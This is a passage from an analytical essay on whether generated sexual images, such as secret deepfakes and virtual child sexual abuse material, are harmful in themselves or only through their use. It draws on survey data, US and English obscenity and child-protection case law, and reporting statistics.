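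Privacy doesn't explain well what is wrong with secret deepfakes, though it seems a more familiar basis for the complaint. In *Why deepfake porn harms victims even though it's not really them*, the Indian news site BOOM points out that sexual privacy protects information particular to a person, such as identifying details of their body. A generated nude contains no such information, because the program has invented the body. BOOM still considers private deepfakes wrong, but it warns that treating these pictures as if they revealed the person's real body makes them more harmful, because it encourages the fantasy that an app gives access to someone's body.

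Kirkpatrick admits that some readers will not share the intuition that secret deepfakes are wrong, and that at this point the two sides reach a stalemate. The comparison with a careful stranger who trespasses doesn't resolve it, because the law had already settled who controls a house, whereas the two sides disagree about how much control a person has over their own likeness.

### When the subject finds out

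Harm is much easier to identify once the subject learns of the video. De Ruiter quotes women whom the Huffington Post interviewed in 2019 after others had put their faces into pornographic videos. Kate said she desperately wanted to say "That's not me!" and described panic at having no control over how people used her image. Amy noted that people might believe the video was real. Tina was shocked and said it felt "really weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be". Maya spoke of being violated in an intimate way.

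These accounts are only indirect evidence about pictures that nobody has shared. De Ruiter uses them to describe deepfakes in general, and Amy's fear is about other viewers. Tina's reaction is the most relevant because she was reacting to the sight of her own face, which would make sense even if only she and the maker had seen the video.

If someone falsely told Tina that such a video existed, she might be just as distressed, which suggests that the harm comes from the news rather than the picture. But people who discover a burglary are upset because they think the burglar has already wronged them, and the women's distress seems to be of the same kind. Their testimony shows that discovering a sexual deepfake can hurt badly, but it can't settle whether the maker had wronged them before they knew, because their distress depends on believing that the maker had.

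### How people judge a secret video

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them. The 18 scenarios varied the creator (an intimate partner or a stranger), what the video showed (the respondent performing a sexual act, saying something or playing a sport) and the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Each respondent received three scenarios at random and, for each, rated five kinds of conduct on a five-point scale from "totally unacceptable" to "totally acceptable".

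The table gives the median percentage of people, across the scenarios, who called the conduct somewhat or totally unacceptable. The other columns are odds ratios, which show how a change in the scenario affected the odds of a more favourable rating. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If someone had a 10 percent chance of giving a sexual video at least a neutral rating, an odds ratio of 13.39 for sport would mean about a 60 percent chance of their rating a sports video that way.

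| Conduct | Unacceptable (median) | Sport rather than sexual act | Speech rather than sexual act | Entertainment rather than harm | Sexual pleasure rather than harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the video | 89.5% | 13.39 | 5.44 | 18.92 | 7.42 |
| Sharing it privately | 94.4% | 34.72 | 11.01 | 11.49 | 1.35* |
| Sharing it publicly | 94.4% | 66.61 | 19.49 | 10.57 | 1.15* |
| Resharing it | 94.2% | 32.36 | 12.47 | 5.51 | 0.92* |
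| Seeking it out | 52.8% | 7.26 | 3.40 | 4.94 | 1.37* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from 1.

Respondents condemned creating a video almost as widely as sharing it, but less severely. The odds of a more favourable rating were about half as high for private sharing as for creation, and about a quarter as high for public sharing. People rated creation for sexual pleasure much more leniently than creation meant to cause harm, but this difference disappeared once the creator shared the video.

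The video's content also made a large difference. When an intimate partner made a video of the respondent playing a sport for entertainment, 32 percent found it unacceptable. When a partner made a sexual video for sexual pleasure, 82 percent did, and respondents tolerated this more than any other sexual scenario. They weren't objecting to nudity as such. Of 154 people who had rated a sexual video made by a partner, 116 thought it totally acceptable for couples to send each other real nude pictures, but none of them thought it totally acceptable for a partner to make a synthetic one without their knowledge.

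Respondents made many of the same points as the philosophers. One thought a partner's sexual video was fine "as long as it doesn't get shared". Another called a stranger's video "a violation of my body". A third disliked the idea but said that nobody could stop a stranger from fantasising, writing the fantasy down or drawing it. A few people, most of them men, were flattered that a partner would make such a video. Men were also more accepting of creation overall (odds ratio 2.45).

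### Innocent content, sexual purpose

The most revealing scenario for the dispute about pixels is a video of someone playing a sport, made for its creator's sexual pleasure. It shows nothing that the subject would mind a stranger seeing. For sport videos made by a stranger, a second regression by Brigham and colleagues implies that the odds of a better rating were about 9.5 times as high when the purpose was entertainment as when it was harm, but only about 1.7 times as high when it was sexual pleasure. One person wrote, "It just grosses me out, even if it's just sports".

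Brigham and colleagues say that people found a sport video made for sexual pleasure less acceptable than a sexual video made for the same reason. Their regression implies the opposite, with the odds of acceptability about four times as high for the sport video. The estimate has a wide margin of error, but the figures suggest that respondents cared about both content and purpose. They judged the same sport video very differently when its purpose changed, yet still preferred it to a sexual video made for the same purpose. A theory based on only one of these factors can't explain both results.

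The purpose here also exists only in the maker's mind. Respondents who condemned the sport video were objecting to something that would never be seen by them or affect them, which is close to what Feinberg called profound offence. Feinberg would not have accepted such offence as a ground for a criminal law unless the video also violated someone's rights. A supporter of Kirkpatrick would say that the video does violate the subject's rights, because it overrides their authority over their own face.

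### What attitudes can tell us about harm

Earlier research also found that people judge private use more leniently. In a 2022 study by Dean Fido and colleagues, as summarised by Brigham and colleagues, participants thought creating a deepfake for personal sexual gratification was less harmful and less criminal than sharing one. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in ten countries and found that few had heard of sexual deepfakes, but respondents believed victims had a right to be upset.

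None of this measures harm directly. Brigham and colleagues asked what was acceptable, and people can find conduct unacceptable because it is harmful, violates a right or disgusts them. They told respondents to assume that they were unaware of the video, which matches Öhman's first guarantee, but not that the video couldn't leak. Some respondents who condemned making the video may have expected its creator to share it. Respondents also couldn't rate a video of themselves while remaining unaware of it, so their answers may reflect how it would feel to find out.

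Fido and colleagues did ask about harm, and their participants thought that deepfakes of celebrities did less of it, especially when the celebrity was a man. That may be true, or people may just feel less sympathy for the famous. Treating the ratings as a measure of harm would also mean concluding that making a sexual deepfake and keeping it secret is worse than seeking one out, since only about half of respondents objected to the latter in the median scenario. Yet a stranger who finds and watches a deepfake adds to its audience, unlike a maker who keeps one secret. Brigham and colleagues suggest that respondents were more accepting of seeking out a video because people feel little responsibility for what they do online as one of many anonymous viewers.

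The surveys are much better evidence of what people would object to, which on de Ruiter's theory is the main thing a maker needs to know. A man who secretly makes a sexual video of his partner may sincerely believe she would be flattered. Some respondents said they would be, but more than four in five found even that scenario unacceptable. He therefore has no good reason to assume her consent, and he could have asked her.

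## What does obscenity law judge, the picture or its use?

Obscenity law is much older than the argument about deepfakes, and it depends less on whether people consented to appear in a picture. To decide whether a picture is obscene, a court mainly considers what it shows and how it may affect the people who see it. Judges have also had to decide many times whether the same material can be obscene or lawful depending on who has it. The answer matters greatly in the United States, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover obscenity.

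### The three parts of the Miller test

The modern American test comes from the US Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had advertised illustrated sex books by post, and five brochures that nobody had asked for reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California. The manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police, and a jury convicted Miller. The Court sent the case back to California for reconsideration under a new test. A work is obscene only if all of the following are true:

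1. "The average person, applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one.
2. The work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. The work as a whole lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

Jurors judge the prurient appeal of content by how an imagined average viewer would react to it. The US Supreme Court chose an average viewer so that jurors would not convict a seller because of what might upset an unusually sensitive one. Courts sometimes consider the actual audience instead. In a case described in the Supreme Court's *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the government tried to confiscate sexual material that the Institute for Sex Research at Indiana University was importing. A federal court refused to allow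 this in 1957 because the material would not appeal to the prurient interest of the researchers who were going to use it.

Patent offensiveness depends most on what the picture shows. State law must define the sexual conduct in advance, and the Court's examples included depictions of real or simulated sexual acts and "lewd exhibition of the genitals". A picture that shows no sexual conduct cannot be obscene, however cruelly somebody uses it. But jurors apply local standards here too, and the Court saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what Las Vegas tolerates. It also accepted that two juries might disagree about the same material. Identical brochures can therefore be obscene in one place and lawful in another, so what a picture shows does not alone determine whether it is obscene.

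Miller argued that once a court has found material not to be obscene, the state can never again claim that it is. A judge in Los Angeles County had dismissed an earlier prosecution over the same brochures, though that case apparently concerned a different time and setting. The US Supreme Court left Miller's argument to the California courts.

The serious-value requirement does the most to protect medicine and art. The Court gave the example of medical books, which need graphic pictures of anatomy. Jurors consider the whole work, including the text and pictures around the one that troubles them. That surrounding material must be more than decoration, since the Court repeated an earlier warning that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf will not save an otherwise obscene book.

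In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the US Supreme Court ruled that a work's value does not vary with local approval. Jurors must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, not whether an ordinary member of their community would. A jury in a town that dislikes nude art may find a drawing patently offensive, but it must still acquit the artist if a reasonable person would see serious artistic value in it.

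### One book, two sellers

None of the three parts mentions marketing, but the US Supreme Court had already decided in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966) that marketing could count. Ralph Ginzburg had mailed out a newsletter, a magazine called EROS, and *The Housewife's Handbook on Selective Promiscuity*, which its author presented as her sexual autobiography. She had earlier printed the Handbook herself and sold more than 12,000 copies by offering it to members of medical and psychiatric associations. Several witnesses said they found it useful in their professional practice. The government's lawyer told the trial court that there would have been no prosecution if Ginzburg had sold only to physicians.

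Ginzburg instead advertised the Handbook to the general public for its sexual content, and promised a refund if Post Office censorship stopped a copy from arriving. For EROS, the publishers had sought mailing privileges from the post offices of Intercourse and Blue Ball, Pennsylvania. The Court called this pandering, and held that in a close case, how a seller markets sexual material can help establish that it is obscene. Buyers promised titillation look for it, and brazen advertising makes the material more offensive to people who dislike such material. A court can also use the advertising to check whether the seller offered the work for the value that lawyers later claim for it.

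Justice William O. Douglas dissented, taking in effect the pixel view of books. He wrote that a book "should stand on its own," whatever tricks people use to sell it, and that no advertisement could make the Song of Solomon less worthy of protection.

The majority may have treated the advertising as evidence of what the Handbook was like all along, or as something that could make one sale a crime while another sale of the same text stayed lawful. The Court described pandering as "probative with respect to the nature of the material", which suggests the first reading. But it also said that a conviction need not suppress a publication or discourage people from distributing it properly. That makes sense only if the offence lay partly in how Ginzburg sold the book.

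On the same day, the US Supreme Court decided a case about the eighteenth-century novel known as *Fanny Hill*. Massachusetts had brought the case against the book itself, and neither side had offered evidence about how it was sold. Three of the justices who voted to reverse the ban wrote that a court judging a book in the abstract must consider "all possible uses" of it. They said the risk of pandering alone could not justify a ban if the book had some value in the hands of other publishers. Under the standard they applied, a work was obscene only if it was "utterly without redeeming social value". The Court later replaced that standard with a less protective one in *Miller*.

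Whether selling a picture is a crime can depend on the buyer's age as well as the seller's methods. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld a shopkeeper's conviction for selling a minor "girlie" magazines that were not obscene for adults.

### Three reels in a desk drawer

Officers searching Robert Stanley's house in Georgia for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of film in a desk drawer. They watched the films on a projector in the house and arrested him for possessing obscene matter. The US Supreme Court assumed that the films were obscene but held that a state could not make it a crime merely to have them at home.

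Georgia argued that it could protect Stanley's mind from obscenity just as it could protect his body. The Court answered that a state has no right to control a person's private thoughts. Georgia also argued that such films might lead to sexual violence. The Court found little evidence for this and said a state could no more ban possession on that ground than it could ban chemistry books.

In *Ginzburg*, the way a seller used the material helped to decide whether it was obscene. Stanley's films were obscene by assumption, and the private setting limited what the state could do about them. That setting resembles the case of the secret deepfake, but the decision doesn't tell us whether making one is wrong. Georgia claimed to be protecting Stanley and the public, and nobody complained that the films used their face. (Stanley's reach is also in dispute in *United States v. Anderegg*, over AI-generated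 pictures of children who do not exist, a kind of material the Court had considered in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.)

### Who is likely to see it?

English courts have treated obscenity as a crime since 1727, when one convicted the bookseller Edmund Curll for publishing *Venus in the Cloister*, according to Index on Censorship's *Free Speech and the Law Obscene Publications* (2020). The leading test for nearly a century came from *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), a case about an anti-Catholic pamphlet. Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn asked whether the material tended to deprave and corrupt people whose minds were open to immoral influences and who might get hold of it. Material could therefore be judged obscene for everyone because of its likely effect on the most impressionable readers, and the pamphlet seller's religious motive was no excuse. American courts used the test too, but by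 the time of *Miller* the US Supreme Court was calling it "discredited".

Parliament kept the phrase "deprave and corrupt" in the *Obscene Publications Act 1959* but changed whose corruption a court considers. The court now judges the effect of an article, taken as a whole, on the people likely to see it, "having regard to all relevant circumstances". It must disregard later publication by other people unless the defendant could reasonably have expected it. When police seize a shop's stock, the court must assume that copies would reach the public only in the way the circumstances make likely.

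*Obscene Publications*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, treats the audience as a central question, most often whether children are likely to see the material. Sending it to one person counts as publishing it. Defendants gain little by arguing that their customers were already depraved, because the courts have held that the Obscene Publications Act also protects such people from further corruption.

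A defendant in England can also avoid conviction by proving that publication was for the public good, because it served "science, literature, art or learning" or some other object of general concern. A work's value can therefore justify publishing it even though it is obscene, whereas in the United States a work with serious value isn't obscene at all. Since the English defence concerns a particular publication, it could protect a medical school but not a sex shop selling the same pictures.

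### A scene cut out of a film

The *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* moved closer to judging content by making it an offence to possess extreme pornography, even if the image is never published. The image must be both pornographic and extreme. It is pornographic if it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced "solely or principally for the ...". It is extreme if it is grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene and shows, explicitly and realistically, an act on a short list that includes rape, life-threatening acts and sex with animals. The people or animals must look real to a reasonable person, but they need not be real. Because the Act covers images "produced by any means", an AI-generated picture can qualify.

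The Act exempts recordings of films that an official body has classified for release. Suppose a classified thriller contains a violent sexual scene of a kind on the list. The exemption covers somebody who owns the whole film, but somebody who saves only that scene, or even one frame of it, loses the exemption if it must reasonably be assumed that it was extracted solely or principally for sexual arousal. The prosecution still has to prove that the extract is pornographic and extreme. This is easier without the story, because under the Act an image that a court might have found pornographic by itself may be found not pornographic as part of a narrative.

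This looks like a rule about use, because the frame is the same in the film and in the extract, but the court infers a purpose from the image and any series of images around it, not from what the possessor actually had in mind. A film student who cut out the scene for an essay might therefore have a recording that looks like pornography, and would then need to prove the separate defence of having a "legitimate reason" for possessing it.

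The CPS's *Extreme Pornography* (2019) gives the government's original reasons for the offence, which were to protect people who take part in making violent sexual material and to protect society, particularly children, from exposure to it. A wholly generated scene has no participants, so the case for punishing its possession rests mainly on exposure. Yet the Act can treat generated pictures more harshly than real recordings. People who directly took part in some of the listed acts have a defence if nobody suffered non-consensual harm, but that defence seems unavailable for a generated picture because no act took place.

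The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to possess or publish pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation. The law firm Stuart Miller Solicitors gives the offence's start date as 29 June 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that the image may be acted or AI-generated, as long as the people in it look real to a reasonable person.

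### A leaflet about sex after heart surgery

The scar picture is an easy case under all these laws. A bare chest with a scar is not sexual conduct, so the picture isn't obscene in the United States even when somebody sends it with a jeering message. In England, it is unlikely to corrupt anyone, and it shows none of the acts on the 2008 list. Obscenity law therefore doesn't help the humiliated colleague. An English prosecutor would have to consider the other offences the CPS lists, such as sending an indecent or grossly offensive article to cause distress.

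Suppose the hospital wants a second leaflet, about resuming sex after heart surgery. The illustrator generates a realistic, explicit picture of two adults in a position that puts little strain on the chest. The picture's legal status depends heavily on what somebody does with it.

| Use of the picture | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital prints it in the leaflet | Lawful, because the leaflet has serious scientific value | Lawful, because it is unlikely to corrupt patients and serves the public good |
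| A website sells it to adults as pornography | Possibly obscene, and the advertising could tip a close case | Unlikely to be obscene, because the act is lawful and consensual |
| A website sells it to children | States may apply a stricter test | Much more likely to be obscene |
| Somebody keeps a copy at home | Lawful, even if the picture is obscene | Lawful, because nobody is publishing it and the act is not extreme |

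The English answers about websites rely on Crown Prosecution Service guidance, which discourages prosecutions over lawful, consensual acts when the likely audience is adult and not otherwise vulnerable. In the United States, an artist who hung the picture in a gallery could argue that it had serious artistic value, and a cartoonist who used it to mock a health minister could argue that it had serious political value, but either would need a jury to agree.

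### What is the whole work when there is only one picture?

American jurors must consider the work as a whole, which is easy with the leaflet. A newly generated picture has no surrounding work, and it may later become part of several. If a court judges the picture alone, it may find no serious value in it, even though the same picture would have plenty of value beside the hospital's advice. The court could also consider the prompt and the other pictures from the same session, but the eventual audience may never see those. It seems more sensible to judge what the defendant published or showed, because that is what the audience saw.

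This approach would invite people to add respectable padding, which courts have dealt with before. The trial judge in *Ginzburg* objected to only four of the fifteen articles in EROS but found the whole issue obscene, reasoning that the publishers had included the inoffensive articles to insulate the rest. The US Supreme Court accepted this because the evidence of pandering supported it. Courts could respond the same way to a website that pasted a paragraph about heart surgery under the explicit picture.

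English courts have more detailed instructions. Under the *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, an article made up of distinct items is obscene if any one of them is. Under the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, the court looks at the image itself and at any series of images that can provide a context for it. Four variations generated from one prompt might count as a series, but they would provide little context. The provision also mentions only images, so on a strict reading, neither the words of a leaflet nor the prompt can help show that a picture isn't pornographic, although both could support a defence of legitimate reason.

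A company that filters generated pictures usually has to judge them before any larger work exists, much as the Massachusetts court judged *Fanny Hill* without evidence of how anyone sold it. If the company allowed every picture with a possible valuable use, as the three justices' reasoning would suggest, it would have to allow the explicit picture to everyone who asked for it.

### Can anyone know in advance?

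Critics have long said that these tests are too vague. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Ginzburg*, objected that the publisher was going to prison for five years for something nobody "could possibly have known to be criminal". The justices issued fourteen separate opinions in three obscenity cases that day. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result in *Pope* but doubted that anyone could assess artistic value objectively, since accomplished people had found art "in the replication of a soup can" (quoted in CBLDF's *Obscenity Case Files*, 2013). Index on Censorship calls England's 1959 definition "notoriously vague".

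Justice William Brennan, who had written the majority opinion in *Ginzburg*, had come to believe by 1973 that no formula could adequately separate obscenity from protected speech. He would still have let states keep obscene material from children and unwilling adults. His proposal would have made the law depend much more on use. The majority in *Miller* objected that states would still have to say which pictures are obscene in order to keep them from children.

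The majority replied to the charge of vagueness that the Constitution does not demand "impossible standards". A law can give fair warning even if some borderline cases are hard to decide, and under the new test sellers would risk prosecution only for material showing "hard core" conduct that state law had described. English prosecutors get some certainty from the CPS, which tells them to ask whether the material shows criminal conduct.

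This answer is adequate for somebody who knowingly sells hard-core films. It helps the illustrator less, who can look up the sexual acts in a statute but can't look up a community's standards or predict what a future jury will think of the leaflet. The parts of the test that are hardest to predict are also the ones that let jurors consider audience and setting. Parliament's list of extreme acts is easier to apply because it mostly covers content, but a list of acts alone would not distinguish the leaflet from pornography.

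Local standards create another problem for anyone who serves the whole country. In 1964 two justices warned that sellers would withhold material from some places rather than risk prison to find out what each one tolerated. The US Supreme Court replied in *Miller* that a national standard could suppress just as much, by banning material in places where people accept it. Under local standards, a company that offers one image generator in all fifty states is safest following the strictest community, so the hospital in a more tolerant one may lose its picture.

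## What harm remains when no real child was photographed?

The US Supreme Court first let states ban sexual photographs and films of children on the ground that someone had abused a child to make them. An obscenity prosecutor, by contrast, doesn't need to name a victim. Courts call child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "virtual" when no real child appears in it. Narayanan and Kapoor listed AI-generated CSAM among the few kinds of content that are wrong however anyone uses them. Whether that is true of virtual CSAM depends on which harms remain when no real child was photographed.

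### A permanent record

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a man had sold two films to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court struck down the state's law because it also covered works such as medical books, which the Miller test for obscenity would have protected. The US Supreme Court reversed and held that CSAM needs its own test.

The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit summarised the reasons for treating films that sexually exploit children as a separate category of speech in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which Law.co publishes in full. Protecting children from sexual exploitation is an aim "of surpassing importance". The films are a permanent record of what happened to the child, and their circulation makes the injury worse. Selling them gives people a financial motive to make more. Their value is slight at best, and a separate category for them was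 consistent with the Supreme Court's earlier decisions about speech.

Most of this reasoning is about harm done in making the picture. Even the harm done by circulating it depends on how it was made, because a picture can only record abuse if the abuse took place.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended the reasoning to a man who had four such photographs at home. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protects people who keep obscene films at home. The Court answered that Georgia had been trying to control Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to destroy the market for the photographs to protect the children in them. It also cited evidence that abusers use such pictures to persuade other children to take part in sexual activity.

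### The Court considers virtual images

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexual conduct. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged this wording, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The ban went beyond obscenity, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*. But the Court said the law in *Ferber* had targeted how a work was produced, not its content. Producing a virtual image involves no abuse, so the image is not a record of abuse.

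The government also had four arguments about what might happen after someone made a virtual image. The Court rejected them all.

| The government's argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Abusers could use virtual images to seduce children | The state can't ban speech fit for adults because children might get hold of it |
| The images encourage paedophiles to commit crimes | The government had shown only a remote connection between the images and abuse |
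| A ban would help to eliminate the market for real CSAM | If the two were interchangeable, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children |
| Investigators can't easily tell virtual images from real ones | The state can't suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech |

The decision didn't cover innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual. Nobody had challenged the ban on those, and the Court remarked that they affect real children's interests and so are closer to the films in *Ferber*.

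Congress tried again in 2003 with a law against obscene pictures of minors, which expressly applies even if the minor does not exist. A prosecutor under this law doesn't have to show that anyone abused a child, but must persuade a jury that the picture is obscene.

### Four charges against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated CSAM. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, and a grand jury in Wisconsin indicted him for producing, distributing and possessing obscene pictures of minors, and for transferring them to someone under sixteen. Prosecutors allege that he made the pictures on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. They concede that the pictures don't depict an actual child and can't be linked to one.

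Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss all four charges, and in February 2025 it dismissed only the possession charge. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, explains why the other three remained. The judge held that *Stanley* addressed only possession and that the Supreme Court had not extended it to production in the 55 years since. The judge also kept the charges for distributing the pictures and sending them to a minor, neither of which is a private act.

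The government appealed only on the possession charge, so the Seventh Circuit didn't rule on the other three. On 25 August 2026, the court decided that the law was unconstitutional as applied to what Anderegg had allegedly kept at home.

The judges first asked whether *Stanley* covered the case. The government pointed out that its charge required a link to interstate or foreign commerce, and that Anderegg's computer provided one. The judges replied that Stanley's reels of film had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. The judges disagreed because the decision had depended on where Stanley kept the films, not on what they showed.

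The judges then asked whether virtual CSAM should be an exception, as real CSAM is under *Osborne*. The government said that offenders could use it for grooming, that it might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes made prosecutions harder. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. The Court had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the government had repeated its old claims.

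The judges said they had "some misgivings" about applying a decision made when today's generators were probably unimaginable, but that they had to follow it. Two of the three, Judges Lee and Kolar, added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They recalled that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that technology might one day make it impossible to prove that a picture showed a real child. Thomas thought the government might then have a compelling reason to regulate a narrow category of lawful images.

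Anderegg won only a narrow right. In January 2026 a federal judge in Florida refused to extend it to a man whose phone officers had found on him at a diner, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, published that August. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a 2025 case about anime images, another appeals court upheld a conviction under the same part of the 2003 law as Anderegg's production and distribution charges. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

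The right is narrower still for people who use generators, because they produce the obscene pictures they keep, whereas someone who owns an obscene film usually got it from someone else. Under the trial court's ruling, Anderegg had a constitutional right to keep such a picture at home but could go to prison for making it.

### Real faces and real photographs

The best evidence of remaining harm concerns the use of real children's likenesses. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected abuse from companies and the public in the United States. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse material identified in 2024 and 2025 alone. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. In a lawsuit that the National Association of Attorneys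 General describes, a 16-year-old girl in New Jersey alleges that classmates used an app to turn photographs she had posted at 14 into sexual images, and that she can't find out how far they have spread.

These children have been harmed in every sense Feinberg recognised. But their cases don't show that a picture resembling nobody is harmful, and American law already treats the two kinds of picture differently. Prosecutors can use the ordinary CSAM statutes, without proving obscenity, when a generated picture shows an identifiable child. A likeness that nobody intended is harder to classify. The association notes that it is still open whether a fully generated picture could identifiably depict an existing child, given that generators learn from photographs of real ones.

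Training an image model on photographs of real abuse may itself be a harm. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that LAION-5B, a widely used collection of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM. The collection's maintainers later updated it to address this, but early versions of Stable Diffusion had already been trained on data that included some illegal material. If a developer uses a photograph of someone's abuse to build a product, that person has a strong complaint, even if no picture the product makes looks like them.

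There is good evidence that this has happened, but it is much harder to show that those photographs influenced any particular picture. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also warn that a model may be able to produce CSAM without having learned from any, so the argument doesn't apply to every virtual picture. It applies most clearly when offenders adapt a generator using pictures of a known victim. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove CSAM from the internet, says in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts have found such models in circulation. It describes them as turning a single instance of abuse into something offenders can renew and trade.

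Judges Lee and Kolar suggested that the market for virtual CSAM could increase demand for real abuse photographs if makers want them to train their models on. This could matter legally because demand for real material was Ohio's concern in *Osborne*. The judges cited research showing that a training set had contained abuse photographs, but nothing that measured such demand.

### Children, investigators and offenders

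The Seventh Circuit accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and Anderegg is accused of sending his AI-generated images to a minor. The practice is well documented, but it is less clear how much virtual images add to it when an abuser could use other pictures. Grooming is a harm of use, and prosecutors can address it directly by charging the abuser with sending obscene material to a minor. Blackmail is also a harm of use, but it usually requires a likeness of the victim. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sexual extortion. Among the reports with identifiable tactics, 11 percent involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery of the child.

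AI-generated images can also hinder investigators, who may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist while a real one needs help. Offenders may also disguise real photographs as computer-generated ones. NCMEC has said that even images of no real child strain resources and impede the identification of victims. Its account is credible because it comes from people who do the work, but it doesn't show how many investigations have suffered.

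Of the remaining harms, the burden on investigators comes closest to being in the pixels, because it depends on how real a picture looks. But a picture takes up investigators' time only once it reaches them.

The evidence is weakest on whether virtual images make people more likely to abuse children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that some users may progress from legal pornography to more extreme material, and that others who have so far resisted a sexual interest in children may give in because a synthetic picture seems safe or legal. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper presents them as risks, not measured effects. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also reject the claim that virtual CSAM could reduce harm by giving people with a sexual interest in children an alternative.

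The Seventh Circuit itself looked at some of the research and called the results inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9 percent of people convicted of possessing CSAM had also engaged in other aggravating conduct, earlier or at the same time. This doesn't show that the pictures caused that conduct, since the same interest could lead to both. In 2012 the commission reported that, according to most research at the time, viewing CSAM does not by itself cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. These findings also come mainly from people who viewed pictures of real children.

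In 2002, the Supreme Court reasoned that synthetic images indistinguishable from real CSAM would drive the real images out of the market. The Internet Watch Foundation now finds synthetic material that is often indistinguishable from photographs, but it remains a small share of the material the foundation handles. Realistic fakes clearly haven't replaced real abuse images, though that doesn't mean they increase demand for real ones.

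The foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, claims more broadly that every item of AI-generated CSAM violates the most basic rights to "safety, dignity, and childhood itself". If the picture shows an identifiable child, those rights are clearly that child's, but if it shows no real child, the claim has to be about children as a group, much like Öhman's argument that deepfake pornography as a practice degrades women. As with Öhman's argument, it is then hard to explain what harm a single picture adds if it is kept secret.

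### What the figures count

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. The foundation reports this as a 26,385 percent increase, which is so large because the 2024 count was so small. It put 65 percent of the AI videos in Category A, its most severe class, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos it saw that year. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the illegal AI images.

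These counts cover only what the foundation's analysts found and assessed, so they don't measure how much exists. They do show that realistic video went from rare to common within a year. The headline figures don't separate pictures of identifiable children from pictures of children who don't exist, the distinction American law depends on.

The American figures have caused confusion. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained no information anyone could act on. Amazon had been scanning pictures from the public web before using them to train its models, and reported every suspected match. Its staff later reviewed the matches, judged 99.60 percent to be false positives, and confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM.

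*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, January 2026) traces how report counts came to be mistaken for counts of generated images. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for abuse photographs in training data and for newly generated pictures. In July 2025 the New York Times reported 485,000 "A.I.-related" reports in half a year under a headline about generated images flooding the internet. About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's involved a generated picture. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that generated material was proliferating. Judges Lee and Kolar also cited the article, but for the point that generated images can now fool the human eye.

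More specific counts are smaller. NCMEC says more than 7,000 of the 2025 reports were about users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, while over 133,000 had a connection with AI that the reporting company hadn't explained. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Even if all of these had arrived in 2025, they would be about 0.26% of the 61.8 million files NCMEC counts for that year in *The Work Never Stops*. The true share may be higher, because companies labelled only about 11,000 files as AI-generated in those three years.

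### English law starts from appearance

The *Protection of Children Act 1978* applies to "indecent" photographs of children, a lower threshold than obscenity, and a 1988 Act made possession alone a crime. In 1994 Parliament added "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* explains that this term long covered mainly altered photographs, because most computer graphics looked like drawings. A separate 2009 Act covers images that don't look photographic. The realistic pictures that AI generators now produce probably count as pseudo-photographs.

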